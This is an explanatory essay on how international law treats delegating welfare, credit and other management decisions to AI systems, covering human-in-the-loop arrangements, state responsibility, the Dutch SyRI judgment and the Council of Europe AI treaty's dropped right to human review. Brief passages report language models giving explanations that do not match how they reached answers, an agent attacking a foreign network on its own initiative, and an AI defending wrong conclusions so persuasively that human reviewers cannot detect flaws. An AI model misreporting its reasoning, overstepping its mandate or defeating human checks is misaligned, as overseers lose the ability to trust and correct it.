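# Transferring management decisions from humans to AI systems in international law

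## What does it mean to transfer a decision from a human to a machine?

A management decision is one by which an authority or organisation governs people or resources. Examples include a welfare office refusing a benefit, an employer dismissing a worker, a bank turning down a borrower and a commander ordering an attack. Many of these bodies now use software to score, rank or decide cases. Delegating a decision means letting a system's output settle it in practice, while a person or body remains legally responsible. A growing set of international rules and proposals covers how far delegation may go and what part a human must keep.

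Some of the software learns patterns from large amounts of data, and some is simpler and only applies rules that a programmer wrote. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor, which polices data use by the EU's own institutions, covers both. The software does not always replace the official. *The Spectrum of AI Integration* (2024), a study of benefits adjudication in the United States, argues that government AI is often not an autonomous decision-maker.

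More capable systems could make these decisions faster and more consistently, and present error rates leave room for improvement. Blake's *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* (2026) reports that SNAP, the food-assistance programme that serves roughly 36 million Americans, had a payment error rate of 10.62 percent in fiscal year 2025, counting both underpayments and overpayments. Michigan, Nevada and West Virginia have invested in AI tools that flag doubtful cases. But the same tools raise fears. A state that must pay for its errors can lower the rate by demanding more proof from everyone, and some people who qualify will then go without. Critics also fear bias and reasoning too opaque to contest. Participants in *People can change, and patterns can be broken* (2026), a study built on scenarios that included prison, jobs and mortgages, valued human deciders for considering a person's circumstances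 as well as the numbers.

### Automating a task and augmenting a person

Management scholars distinguish automation, in which a machine takes over a human task, from augmentation, in which a human and a machine work closely together on a task. *Artificial Intelligence and Management* (Raisch and Krakowski, 2021) takes these definitions from three popular business books, all of which urged companies to augment their managers rather than replace them. This advice seems easy to follow. A company can automate tasks whose rules it can write down, such as processing invoices, and keep managers for tasks whose rules it cannot, such as choosing recruits.

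Raisch and Krakowski object that the line between augmentation and automation holds only for one task at one moment. Their example is hiring at JP Morgan Chase. Experienced personnel managers spent a year working with an AI system to find reliable predictors of job performance and remove the biased ones. Once they had a robust set of criteria, the bank automated the assessment of candidates, hoping to make it fairer, more consistent and quicker. Augmentation had produced the knowledge that made automation possible. A single case can't establish how often this happens, but it does show why a legal classification can go out of date. An inspector who saw experts working on the assessments in the first year would have found the same task running without them a year later.

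### One welfare claim under four arrangements

Suppose a woman applies for a monthly grant that the law reserves for people without income. Her bank record shows a deposit, which is a loan from her sister, so she qualifies. But an automated system counts the deposit as income and returns "ineligible". The example resembles a real scheme, South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant of R370 (about US$23) a month. The legal scholar Mark Gaffley explains in Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) that the scheme's automated checks looked for any bank deposit, including temporary loans and money received on someone else's behalf.

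Under decision support, a caseworker opens the file, sees a recommendation to refuse the woman's claim because of the deposit, telephones her and grants it. The system supplies an opinion, but the caseworker makes the decision and can depart from that opinion before anything happens to the woman. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) examines Avola, a tool that a Dutch city uses in this way. Avola applies welfare law as coded rules, legal experts validate the code, and caseworkers make the final determination.

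With a human in the loop, no decision takes effect until a person has acted on it. For example, the system may draft a letter refusing a claim, but the letter is sent only after an official approves it. An office can combine this with decision support, because "decision support" describes what the system contributes, while "human in the loop" describes whether the process can finish without a person. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) compares the human in the loop to a gate. *AllotNet* (2026), a proposed model for allocating humanitarian aid, includes such a rule. The system may line up cases for a person to judge, but it "may not reject anyone on its own."

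A human on the loop can stop a decision but does not have to approve it. The woman's refusal goes out on Friday unless a supervisor, who watches the week's refusals on a screen, stops it. If the supervisor is ill, the refusal still goes out on Friday.

In a solely automated decision, no official plays a meaningful part. The bank match triggers the refusal within seconds, and only the woman is likely to change the outcome, by appealing. South Africa's 2022 regulations came close to this. They accepted applications only online and in many cases treated the automated result as definitive, and appeals also ran online.

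Writers use these terms differently. *Human Agency and Oversight*, which reproduces definitions from the EU's expert group on AI, defines "in the loop" as the ability of a human to intervene in every decision cycle, and extends "on the loop" to include intervention during the system's design.

The agency is responsible for the refusal under all four arrangements. Nobody can sue a computer, and an authority should not be able to avoid an appeal by blaming one. Zußner (2026), in *Case 1*, reaches that result for Austria in a case study where an algorithm blocks an application for a bonus. The block counts as the authority's formal refusal, which the applicant can challenge in an administrative court. The arrangements differ in whether any person can explain the refusal. The caseworker who telephoned can give reasons, but a supervisor who never opened the file cannot, and after a solely automated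 refusal the agency has to reconstruct the reasons from its records.

### When the label and the practice differ

Suppose an official has four hundred refusals to approve in one morning and approves them all without reading them. Each claimant has then received what amounts to a solely automated decision, even though the organisation chart shows a human in the loop.

British law now includes this point in its definition. Under the law enforcement provisions, *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), as amended with full effect from February 2026, a decision counts as solely automated when no person played a meaningful part in it. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the country's data protection regulator, applies the same test to organisations generally in its draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). The ICO had already warned in 2019, before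 the amendment, that rubber-stamping a decision does not take it outside the rules on automated decisions. Under its earlier guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about automated decision-making and profiling?*, the test was whether someone "weighs up and interprets" the result before applying it to a person.

Legal safeguards depend on the label, so organisations have a reason to keep a human formally present. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025), a study of ways to stop algorithms from discriminating, warns that this may be enough to avoid the new British safeguards even where the human approves predictions as a matter of routine. On the ICO's reading, it should not be enough. But someone has to prove that the official did not read the file, which is hard for a refused claimant to do. The ICO's own *ADM impact assessment* (2026) reports evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement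 inconsistently.

An official can also read every output and still have no real say in the decision. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment service used an algorithm that sorted jobseekers into three categories, each with a different level of support. Advisers had the authority to override it, but according to the EDPS they had excessive workloads, too little training and no clear guidelines on when to step in, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when it is wrong, can have a similar effect without any pressure from managers. The EDPS therefore recommends that where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the deployer (the body that uses the system under its own authority) should by default treat the system as if it were operating on its own.

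Even when officials are careful, a label can miss a system's role, because labels usually describe the final decision and the system may settle an earlier one. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions is testing a model that selects claims for Universal Credit, the country's main working-age benefit, for review. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reports the department's statement that staff will make all the decisions. A month earlier, the department had told Parliament that it does not use AI "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation", according to UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026). Both statements can be true while a model largely determines whose claim is reviewed, and the review itself may be the only harm to a claimant who has done nothing wrong.

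### Oversight, review and institutional checks

Human oversight means involving a person who can check, correct, override or stop a system's outputs. In the welfare office, a supervisor might notice a strange run of refusals after a software update and halt the system. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) would give such staff the authority to "stop the line" without fear of reprisal.

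Human review covers one decision at a time. An official who reconsiders the decision to refuse the woman, either before the letter goes out or on appeal, may never learn that the bank check fails thousands of others in the same way.

In institutional oversight, auditors, regulators and courts examine the system as a whole and can find patterns that don't show in any single file. The EDPS suggests that auditors sample perhaps 10 percent of the decision logs, including favourable outcomes as well as refusals. Baum and Laux see outside checks as useful also because an official whose approval keeps the process running is part of that process and may lack the distance to judge it. CDT's *Humans in the Loop* (2025), a brief on AI in public benefits, would also give the people who receive the benefits a say in decisions about the system itself.

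The South African grant suggests that one kind of check is a poor substitute for another. Refused applicants could appeal, but the organisations that challenged the scheme in court argued that the databases wrongly excluded people at a rate of 33 percent and that 99 percent of appeals failed, as Roberts reports in *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (2026). These figures come from one party to the lawsuit, and a high failure rate alone could mean that most appeals were weak. But if the error rate is roughly right, the appeals left many wrong refusals in place. The challengers had more success with the High Court, which in January 2025 declared several of the regulations unconstitutional, including those that authorised the automated bank and database checks. The government appealed. According to Damons (2026), in *South Africa*, it warned that expanding the grant as the court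 had ordered could cost up to R139 billion a year, and the Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026 and reserved judgment.

### The legal tools

The South African judges applied a national constitution, but international law uses other instruments, which differ in legal force. The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) defines a treaty as a written agreement between states under international law, and ratification as an act by which a state consents to be bound by a treaty. Soft law consists of texts, such as resolutions and recommendations, that guide states without legally binding them, though courts and the drafters of later treaties may borrow from these texts.

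Regional law applies among the states of one part of the world. European Union regulations have direct effect in member states, much like national statutes. The Council of Europe, a separate and larger organisation best known for the European Convention on Human Rights, works mainly through treaties that each state chooses to join.

Human rights treaties also create positive obligations, which are duties to act to protect a right. A state must not discriminate in its own welfare office, for example, but it may also have to pass laws and appoint inspectors to stop private lenders from discriminating through their scoring software. These obligations matter here because companies make many of the decisions that are delegated to machines.

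Much then depends on what the words of an instrument mean. Articles 31 and 32 of the Vienna Convention set out the method for interpreting them (Villiger, 2009, *Commentary on the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*). An interpreter first reads the treaty in good faith, giving its terms their ordinary meaning in their context and in the light of the treaty's object and purpose. The interpreter may then use the drafting history to confirm that meaning, but may use it to determine the meaning only where the first step leaves it ambiguous or obscure, or leads to a manifestly absurd or unreasonable result.

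A treaty might require "adequate oversight" of automated benefit decisions, and a lawyer for a woman refused benefits might argue that an official must therefore look at every refusal. The ordinary meaning of "oversight" does not help her much, since an annual audit is oversight too. Context might weaken her argument: if a neighbouring article required "human review of each decision" in criminal cases, the drafters evidently knew how to specify it. A preamble that named the protection of individuals from wrongful refusals would support her argument. If the meaning were still ambiguous, the drafting records could settle it, and a record showing that delegates had struck out the word "human" would probably defeat her argument.

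The International Court of Justice followed this order in a territorial case between Libya and Chad. It held that interpretation "must be based above all upon the text of the treaty" and treated the rule in Article 31 as customary law, which binds even states that never joined the Convention. Lawyers still argue about whether drafting records may ever correct a meaning that looks clear, the question posed in *May Preparatory Work be Used to Correct Rather than Confirm*. Article 31 also requires interpreters to consider the parties' later agreements and practice, and other international rules that apply between them. This is one way newer understandings can affect how treaties written before AI systems existed are interpreted.

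## Does general international law limit what a state may delegate to machines?

No general treaty or established rule of customary law specifies how much of its decision-making a state may automate. In 2020, the Council of Europe's expert committee listed sufficient human control and oversight among the principles that existing law did not explicitly guarantee (Amoroso, 2025, *Is There a Human Oversight Requirement in the AI Framework Convention?*). The AI treaty that followed does not mention human oversight in its binding text either. A Russian study of AI's double-edged effect on human rights, *Двойственный характер влияния искусственного интеллекта на реализацию прав человека* (Abashidze and Popovich, 2024), concludes more broadly that international mechanisms exist but still give too little protection.

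A lawyer who thinks a state has delegated too much to machines must therefore derive the limit from rules that states wrote for other purposes. These include the law of state responsibility, which determines whether a machine's decision counts as an act of the state, and human rights law, which sets out what the state owes the person the decision affects.

### When is a machine's decision the state's act?

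The rules on state responsibility are in the International Law Commission's *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), a set of articles by the UN's expert body for developing and codifying international law. The articles are not a treaty, but states and international courts widely treat them as a statement of customary law. A state commits a wrongful act when an act or omission is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations.

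When a welfare office refuses a woman a grant because its software counted a loan from her sister as income, the refusal is an act of the state, just as it would be if a clerk had used a faulty calculator. Under Article 4, the conduct of any state organ is the conduct of the state, whatever the organ's function or rank and whether it belongs to central or city government. The office chose the software, connected it to the bank records and sent the refusal in its own name.

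Under the Commission's commentary, however, a state acts only where a person or group has contributed "some action or omission", and several scholars conclude that a fully autonomous system cannot act for a state under present law. *Treaty-Following AI*, an article proposing that states build AI agents that refuse to violate treaties, replies that the word "some" requires little human involvement. The people who deploy, configure and instruct a system will usually have done enough. This seems right for a welfare office, where somebody decided to let the software issue refusals. The requirement is harder to apply when a government gives an agent a broad goal and the agent then attacks a network abroad on its own initiative. *Treaty-Following AI* warns of a "responsibility gap" in such cases. Its preferred solution is to attribute the agent's conduct to the state because the agent depends completely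 on the state's computing power and instructions. Giving the machine its own legal personality under international law would only blur the state's responsibility.

Conduct can be harder to attribute to the state when a contractor is involved. If a company only supplies the software, the office still makes the decision, so attribution doesn't change. If a statute empowers the company to assess claims itself, Article 5 attributes its conduct to the state so long as it acts in that capacity. Without such a statute, the claimant has to rely on Article 8 and show that the company in fact acted on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. The International Court of Justice has required "effective control" here, so a loosely worded service contract may not be enough. The claimant could also use Article 11, which covers conduct that a state acknowledges and adopts as its own. An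 office that receives a company's list of ineligible people and stops their payments has arguably adopted the company's findings.

Suppose next that the office had instructed the software to ignore loans between relatives, and the software counted them anyway. Article 7 attributes the conduct of an organ or empowered entity to the state even when that body exceeds its authority or disobeys instructions. The International Law Commission points to the same principle in the law of war, where a party is responsible for everything its armed forces do, including acts contrary to orders. The drafters had disobedient people in mind, and writers disagree about whether a program can be an "entity" in this sense. The woman's case doesn't depend on that question, because the office is the organ and the refusal it sent her is its conduct, regardless of how it instructed the software.

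Her position would be weaker if a contractor's system had ignored the instructions. Article 7 covers organs and entities with governmental authority, but not companies that merely act under a state's instructions or control. A government that outsources by contract rather than by statute may therefore be harder to hold responsible when the system goes wrong, which is perverse.

The government probably could not excuse the breach by pleading that nobody foresaw the malfunction. Article 23 excuses a breach caused by *force majeure*, meaning an irresistible force or an unforeseen event, beyond the state's control, that makes it materially impossible to perform the obligation. A state cannot use this excuse if its own conduct helped to cause the situation or if it assumed the risk. A ministry that put an unreliable system in charge of payments has probably done both, and a software error rarely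 makes it impossible to pay a grant. A domestic statute declaring the automated result final would not help, because Article 32 prevents a state from relying on its own law to justify a breach. The state must stop the wrongful conduct and make full reparation for both material and moral damage.

So a state cannot shed responsibility by delegating, but it may still delegate. The International Law Commission (2001) explains in its commentary that the articles on state responsibility contain only secondary rules, which govern what follows from a breach and do not define what states must do. A state that automated every benefit decision and decided every case correctly would breach nothing in the articles. To find a limit on automation itself, one has to look at the state's obligations to individuals.

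### What human rights treaties require of a decision

The two most relevant treaties here are the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty of 1966, and the European Convention on Human Rights of 1950. Neither mentions automated decisions, and their effect on delegation varies considerably depending on the right.

Article 14 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights and Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights entitle people to a hearing before an independent and impartial tribunal when they face a criminal charge or when certain civil rights are at stake. Replacing the judge with a machine would be hard to reconcile with the ordinary meaning of "tribunal". Most management decisions, however, are made by administrative offices, not courts. The European Court of Human Rights has long accepted that an administrative body need not itself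 satisfy Article 6 if a court with full jurisdiction can review its decision. On that approach, an automated refusal does not violate Article 6 merely because nobody heard the person affected first.

Delegating a decision to a machine becomes a problem when a judge asks for the reasons behind it. The Dutch Council of State, the government's legal adviser, warned in an opinion that an authority relying on a self-learning system cannot properly justify its decisions, because its staff do not understand why the system found a connection. It also noted that some algorithms predict the results of court cases fairly accurately without considering the merits.

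Language models can now write out reasons, but those reasons may not be what produced the result. *Treaty-Following AI* describes experiments in which the legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis asked models about rules of customary international law. The models gave plausible answers and correctly described the method for identifying such rules, which is to look for evidence of what states do and what they believe the law to be. But when the researchers pressed them on how they had reached their answers, it turned out that they had instead relied on a general search of the literature, including reports by non-profit organisations.

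Nobody can read a human judge's mind either. Lawyers assess judges partly by how consistently they decide similar cases, and they could test an AI system the same way. A fair hearing probably doesn't require a full account of a model's inner workings, but the woman must at least learn that she was refused because of the deposit, or she can't contest that reason.

**Liberty.** Article 9 of the Covenant and Article 5 of the European Convention prohibit arbitrary detention. The treaties come closest here to requiring a human decision-maker, because the authorities must promptly bring anyone they detain on a criminal charge before a "judge or other officer" with judicial power. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the Covenant, stated in its General Comment No. 35 (2014) that detention before trial must rest on an individualised determination, whereas a risk score estimates how often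 people with similar records reoffended or failed to appear. A judge may use a score as evidence, but if the judge simply follows it, no one has considered what the score leaves out, such as a new job or a sick child.

**Equality.** Article 26 of the Covenant prohibits discrimination in any field that public authorities regulate, while Article 14 of the European Convention prohibits it only in the enjoyment of the Convention's other rights. Involving a human in each decision may do little for equality, since discrimination often shows only across many files and the official may share the prejudice that shaped the data. For this right, a machine decision is most likely to lack the records an outsider needs to compare outcomes between groups, and a justification for any differences in those outcomes.

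Article 2(3) of the Covenant and Article 13 of the European Convention both require states to provide an **effective remedy**. People cannot challenge a risk score they have never heard of. An appeal that only repeats the same bank check is also of little use, which may partly explain why so few appeals reportedly succeeded in the South African grant scheme. The claimant needs notice of the decision and an authority that can consider facts the system ignored and change the outcome. In practice that authority will usually be a person, though the treaties refer only to an "authority".

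Article 17 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights and Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protect private life. Automated decisions tend to need a lot of personal data, often from several agencies, so a claimant can challenge the system without showing that it made a wrong decision about anyone. A group of Dutch organisations challenged SyRI, the Dutch government's system for detecting welfare fraud, on this ground.

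### The SyRI judgment

SyRI (*Systeem Risico Indicatie*) was a legal instrument that the Dutch government used to detect fraud in benefits, allowances and taxes. According to The Hague District Court (2020), municipalities, benefit agencies, the tax authority and other bodies formed an alliance and asked the Minister of Social Affairs to run a project, in which their files were linked under pseudonyms. The law allowed 17 categories of data, including work, tax, property and housing records, and the court found it hard to imagine any personal data that the list did not cover.

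A secret risk model then gave people points for each fraud indicator they matched, with more points for less probable indicators. Anyone whose score passed a threshold became a potential hit. The government gave parliament a few examples, such as a bank balance that had grown exponentially within a year, or several lock-up garages in one neighbourhood combined with many newly registered vehicles. Analysts at the labour inspectorate assessed the decrypted data, checked for false positives and false negatives, and selected the cases that deserved investigation. The minister then issued a risk report on each. Authorities could not impose a sanction based on a risk report alone. SyRI was therefore a form of decision support, with people involved before and after each report.

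Article 8 permits interference with private life only if the interference is in accordance with the law, pursues a legitimate aim and is necessary in a democratic society. A measure is necessary if it answers a pressing social need and strikes a fair balance between the public interest and the intrusion. The government estimated welfare fraud at between half a billion and one billion euros, and the court accepted that there was a pressing need to combat it. The claimants objected that SyRI projects had caught hardly anyone, but the court did not require the government to prove effectiveness in advance. The court left open whether the legislation was clear enough to count as a proper legal basis.

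The government lost on the question of fair balance. It had refused to disclose the risk model and the indicators, arguing that citizens could adjust their behaviour to them. It assured the court that SyRI was only a simple decision tree comparing existing facts, but the court could not check this. Residents were even less able to check, because the law did not require anyone to tell them that SyRI had processed their data or that a risk report on them existed. A report could stay in the register for two years. The judges drew on *S. and Marper v. the United Kingdom* (2008), in which the European Court of Human Rights held that a state claiming a pioneer role in new technology bears a special responsibility for striking the right balance. The court applied this principle to the Netherlands even though the Netherlands did not claim to be a pioneer.

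Secrecy was also decisive on the question of discrimination. The government confirmed that it had used SyRI only in so-called problem districts. The court did not hold that this was discriminatory in itself, but it saw a risk that the model would make biased connections, for example with low income or an immigrant background, and no outsider could verify whether the safeguards removed that risk. No independent body assessed a project as a whole before it began. Each participating agency judged whether its own data were necessary, and the group that advised the minister consisted of organisations with an interest in catching fraud.

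The court considered the analysts' check on the hits insufficient because their method of making the final selection was not public either. This is probably the most useful part of the judgment for understanding the limits of delegation. An official's review of a secret list does not help the people on it to contest their inclusion if the official's criteria are also secret.

Philip Alston, the UN Special Rapporteur on extreme poverty, had warned the court about SyRI in a written brief, and he called the result a "clear victory". But the ruling is quite narrow. The American Society of International Law reported that the court ordered an end to the use of SyRI, but the operative part declares only that the provisions on SyRI do not bind the successful claimants and the people they represent. Agencies kept their general power to exchange data. The court refused to order disclosure of the risk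 models, and it held that risk profiles do not in themselves violate Article 8. It distinguished earlier Dutch cases in which judges had accepted comparisons of limited data sets based on objective criteria. It also declined to decide whether SyRI involved automated decisions that EU data protection law prohibits, and whether it infringed the rights to a fair hearing and an effective remedy.

The judgment comes from a national court of first instance and does not bind other states. Even under its reasoning, a government could perhaps run a more automated system than SyRI without violating Article 8 if it used less data, published its indicators and let an independent body examine the results.

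### Do positive obligations require a human overseer?

Amoroso argues that states have a more general duty to provide human oversight of AI systems that take or substantially inform decisions about people, even though no general treaty requires it. Human rights courts and monitoring bodies already hold that a state must regulate dangerous activities, such as hazardous industries, to reduce foreseeable risks to people's rights. Amoroso argues that these AI systems pose a risk of this kind, and that the state must provide human oversight because humans can often catch the systems' failures and technical safeguards alone cannot replace them.

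The duty to reduce foreseeable risks is well established, and extending it from factories to software is a modest step. It is harder to derive a duty to adopt one particular measure from a duty to do something effective. In *Budayeva v. Russia* (2008), a case about deadly mudslides, the European Court of Human Rights said that the state may in principle choose its means, and that it may fulfil its duty in other ways even if it failed to apply a measure provided for in its own law. Amoroso writes that regulators must take "the most efficient general measures", a stricter standard on which the argument depends.

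Amoroso notes that AI systems misread context, invent facts and are vulnerable to adversarial attacks, in which small changes to an input produce a badly wrong output. These are mostly failures of systems that learn from data or generate text. The South African bank check failed differently, by consistently applying a simple but bad rule. The government could have corrected the error for every applicant at once by changing the rule, whereas caseworkers would have had to correct it one file at a time.

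Amoroso argues that people can catch what machines miss because of a "semantic gap", meaning that AI systems detect statistical correlations but do not understand what their inputs and outputs mean. This is the most contestable claim in the argument, and the research that *Treaty-Following AI* reviews is mixed. Language models share some human biases, such as sensitivity to how a question is framed, and they match people on some new analogy problems. But they respond differently from people when researchers vary those problems, and they can be confused by seemingly harmless changes that would not confuse a person.

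The legal argument requires only that people notice errors the machine makes, for whatever reason, so it does not need a theory of understanding. The bank check missed the sister's loan because it had only a record of a deposit. A system that could also read the woman's explanation might well have classified the money correctly. But *Treaty-Following AI* warns that an AI agent with enough skill in legal reasoning could defend a wrong conclusion so well that its flaws become practically undetectable. If so, human checks may become less valuable as systems improve, even if the systems' understanding never resembles ours.

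Reviewers also introduce errors. Amoroso concedes that humans are fallible but does not work out how this affects the argument. Suppose a system decides 1,000 claims and gets 50 wrong. A reviewer corrects 30 of these but wrongly changes 4 percent of the 950 correct decisions, adding 38 errors and raising the total from 50 to 58. If the system instead gets 200 claims wrong, an equally skilled reviewer corrects 120 and wrongly changes 32 correct decisions, so the total falls from 200 to 112. These numbers are invented, but they show that whether a reviewer reduces errors can depend on how accurate the system already is.

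Under human rights law, however, someone who wrongly loses the money they live on may have a claim against the state, while someone who wrongly receives a payment usually has not suffered a violation. Reviewers who look only at refusals, and may only turn them into grants, cannot add wrongful refusals, though they may cost the treasury money. Amoroso's argument is therefore much stronger for human review of adverse decisions than for human involvement in every decision.

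The conclusion depends above all on the claim that human oversight is irreplaceable. Amoroso limits this claim to the present and the foreseeable future, so the duty could weaken as technology changes. A bigger problem is that the comparison covers only technical safeguards, such as AI systems that check themselves. A state can also publish its criteria, audit samples of decisions, submit the system to independent approval before use, and keep paying claimants until an appeal is over. People do all of these things, but none of them puts a person in or on the loop for each decision. SyRI already had a human check, and the main faults the court found in it were the lack of transparency and of independent review.

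A government can therefore reply that its duty is to secure the right by any effective means, and that it has done so if wrongful refusals are rare and it corrects them quickly. This seems the better legal view for decisions that an authority can reverse, but it is much less convincing where the harm is permanent. Back payment repairs much of the damage from a wrongly refused grant, but nothing can undo a month in a cell, and a year-end audit comes too late for someone already deported to a country where they face torture. In such cases the check has to come before the decision takes effect, and if Amoroso is right about what machines miss, a person has to make it. Amoroso's own account, however, accepts both approval in advance and the power to override a decision afterwards.

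A state that relies on human overseers cannot satisfy the duty merely by appointing them. Amoroso would require human control while the system is running, not only when it is programmed. Overseers need to know the system's typical failures as well as their own field, and the interface should give them intelligible reasons instead of nudging them towards acceptance. Amoroso would also require the organisation to make it safe for overseers to disagree, a condition that the treaty's explanatory report does not address. The Polish employment advisers whose managers discouraged overrides did not have that safety.

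In practice, a case may depend largely on what the state can prove. The Dutch government told the court that inspectors had validated SyRI's risk models, and it lost partly because it gave the judges no way to verify this. A state that removes people from a decision and relies on other safeguards should expect a similar demand for proof. It would need to show, with evidence that someone outside the government can check, how often the system is wrong, whom its errors affect and how many of them are corrected on appeal.

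## Does the Council of Europe's AI treaty require human oversight?

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, the first legally binding international treaty on AI, does not require human oversight. Early drafts included a right to human review of decisions that AI systems made about people, but the negotiators removed it before the Council of Europe (2024) adopted the text on 17 May 2024. Human oversight now appears only in the Explanatory Report, a commentary that accompanies the treaty. Anyone arguing that the treaty requires human oversight would have to show that the commentary can add that duty.

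### Who may join, and who has

According to the Explanatory Report (Council of Europe, 2024), only the Council's member states, the EU, and eleven other states that helped negotiate the treaty, including the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel, may sign it. Any other country, such as South Africa, has to wait until the treaty is in force and then needs an invitation, which requires the consent of every existing party.

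The treaty enters into force at least three months after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it. The EU ratified it on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026) and is the only party on the Council of Europe's list. The Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, a Dutch government record, also showed only this ratification in October 2026, and listed 21 signatures from 15 Council of Europe members, five other states and the EU. No EU country has signed separately. The EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, so its ratification does not count towards the required three.

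Because of the waiting period, the treaty cannot be in force in December 2026, even if several states have ratified it since October. For now, signatories have only the duty not to defeat the treaty's object and purpose, under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention.

### What the treaty covers

The treaty applies to AI systems that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, from their design to their retirement. It exempts research on systems not yet available for use, unless the testing itself could interfere with those interests. Article 2 defines an AI system as one that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". The drafters contrast such systems with simpler software that only executes rules written by people.

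This definition may exclude some of the systems that have caused the most trouble. South Africa's bank check treated any deposit as income, which looks like a rule that a person wrote. The Dutch government described SyRI as a simple decision tree, so it could have argued that the definition excluded SyRI too. Parties may specify the definition further in their own law, but the treaty could protect a claimant refused by a crude program less than one refused by a sophisticated program.

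Article 3 requires each party to apply the treaty to public authorities and to private actors acting on their behalf. According to the commentary, these private actors include companies that work under a contract with an authority. This is an improvement on the general law of state responsibility, under which a claimant may have to prove that the state effectively controlled the contractor.

For other private actors, such as a bank that scores borrowers, a party only has to "address" the risks. It must declare either that it will apply Chapters II to VI of the treaty to these companies or that it will take "other appropriate measures", which may be administrative or even voluntary. Norway declared that it would apply the chapters, while Ukraine chose other measures. The EU will apply the chapters through the AI Act, its general law on AI. A party can change its declaration at any time. Since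 the procedural safeguards are in Chapter IV, whether a rejected borrower can claim them may depend on her country's declaration.

The earliest drafts treated public and private users alike. In December 2023, the negotiators still had three competing proposals on this point. Stoyanova, in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, links the treaty's treatment of public and private actors to the setting in which states negotiated it.

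The treaty's treatment of national security also changed during drafting. The first draft excluded only national defence. ECNL's *Council of Europe must not water down their human rights standards* (2023) reports that in July 2023 civil society groups called for no blanket exemptions for either defence or national security. The final Article 3 exempts both. A party need not apply the treaty to activities that protect its national security interests, on the understanding that it still respects international law, including human rights law. Most of the proposals under discussion in December 2023 referred to "essential" national security interests, but the final text omits the word "essential".

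According to the commentary, the national security exemption is narrow. The treaty covers ordinary police work unless national security is at stake. If a border agency used one risk model both for routine visas and for catching spies, the treaty would still cover its use for visas. The treaty does not cover national defence at all, because the Council of Europe's founding statute excludes it from the organisation's work. A commander who relies on an AI system to choose targets therefore has no obligations under this treaty.

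### How the right to human review disappeared

The 2020 feasibility study had only named human control as a principle that existing law did not guarantee. According to Amoroso, the same committee went further in a December 2021 paper on possible elements of a treaty. As a minimum for the public sector, it wanted a mandatory right to human review of decisions that an AI system took or informed. It also wanted to require public authorities to organise adequate human review of processes that AI supports.

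In June 2022, the chair of the new negotiating committee put this into treaty language. Article 7 of the Council of Europe's *Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2022) provided a right to human review wherever an AI system "substantially informs or takes" decisions that affect a person's human rights, legal rights or interests. People interacting with an AI system would also, where appropriate, have the option of dealing with a human instead. The draft covered private as well as public users of AI, so the right to review would have applied to borrowers as well as welfare claimants.

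Even this draft did not require a human in the loop. A welfare office could still have refused the woman's claim automatically, as long as a person reconsidered the refusal when she asked. The draft also let domestic law set the grounds on which she could ask, and it allowed restrictions for reasons including the country's economic well-being. A ministry facing a hundred thousand requests for review would probably have tried to use that exception.

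The Council of Europe's *Revised Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), dated 6 January, kept both the right to review and the option of dealing with a human. But it covered only decisions affecting human rights and fundamental freedoms, dropping those that affected other legal rights and interests. Someone refused a discretionary business subsidy would have lost protection, since such a subsidy rarely involves a human right.

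The next text, the Council of Europe's *Convention on AI and human rights (draft July 2023)* (2023), left out the right to human review. Article 14 instead provided "effective procedural guarantees, safeguards and rights" to people affected by such decisions. The draft kept the option of dealing with a human. An asterisk marked Article 14 as a proposal by the chair that the committee had not yet discussed. So the chair's redraft was the first to omit the right, after states had gone through the previous version once.

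The results of the second reading, which the Council of Europe (2023) published on 18 December 2023, also omitted the option of dealing with a human. Article 15 now began by "recognising the importance of human review", with "oversight" in brackets as an alternative. Such an opening phrase imposes no duty, but a court could have used it to interpret the guarantees that followed.

The third reading removed this phrase too. The final Article 15 requires effective procedural guarantees where an AI system "significantly impacts upon the enjoyment of human rights". The older wording about a system that "substantially informs or takes decisions" and the mention of human oversight both moved to the commentary on that article.

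The public record does not show who insisted on these changes. The drafting group met behind closed doors, although sixty-eight representatives of civil society and industry had observer status in the wider committee. Closed drafting was unusual for the Council of Europe and drew strong criticism. Amoroso cites press reports that non-member states pushed for the weaker wording, above all the United States, which reportedly opposed any binding language on human involvement in AI decisions. This is plausible, but without minutes outsiders cannot tell how many European governments were privately content with the result.

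Two Council of Europe institutions objected. In March 2024, its Commissioner for Human Rights called for an "explicit safeguard" of the right to human review of automated decisions. On 18 April the Parliamentary Assembly, made up of members of national parliaments, unanimously urged the Committee of Ministers to put human review back into Article 15. Letters published by PACE (2024) show that the Assembly had received a draft of the Explanatory Report about three weeks earlier. It still wanted human review in the treaty itself. The Committee of Ministers, which represents the member governments, adopted the text a month later without this change.

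### What the final text requires

Article 8 resembles the earlier imaginary clause on "adequate oversight". Parties must have "adequate transparency and oversight requirements tailored to the specific contexts and risks". But the commentary describes oversight broadly enough to include audits, certification, ethical guidelines and supervisory authorities. It mentions human oversight once, among measures that parties are "encouraged" to take.

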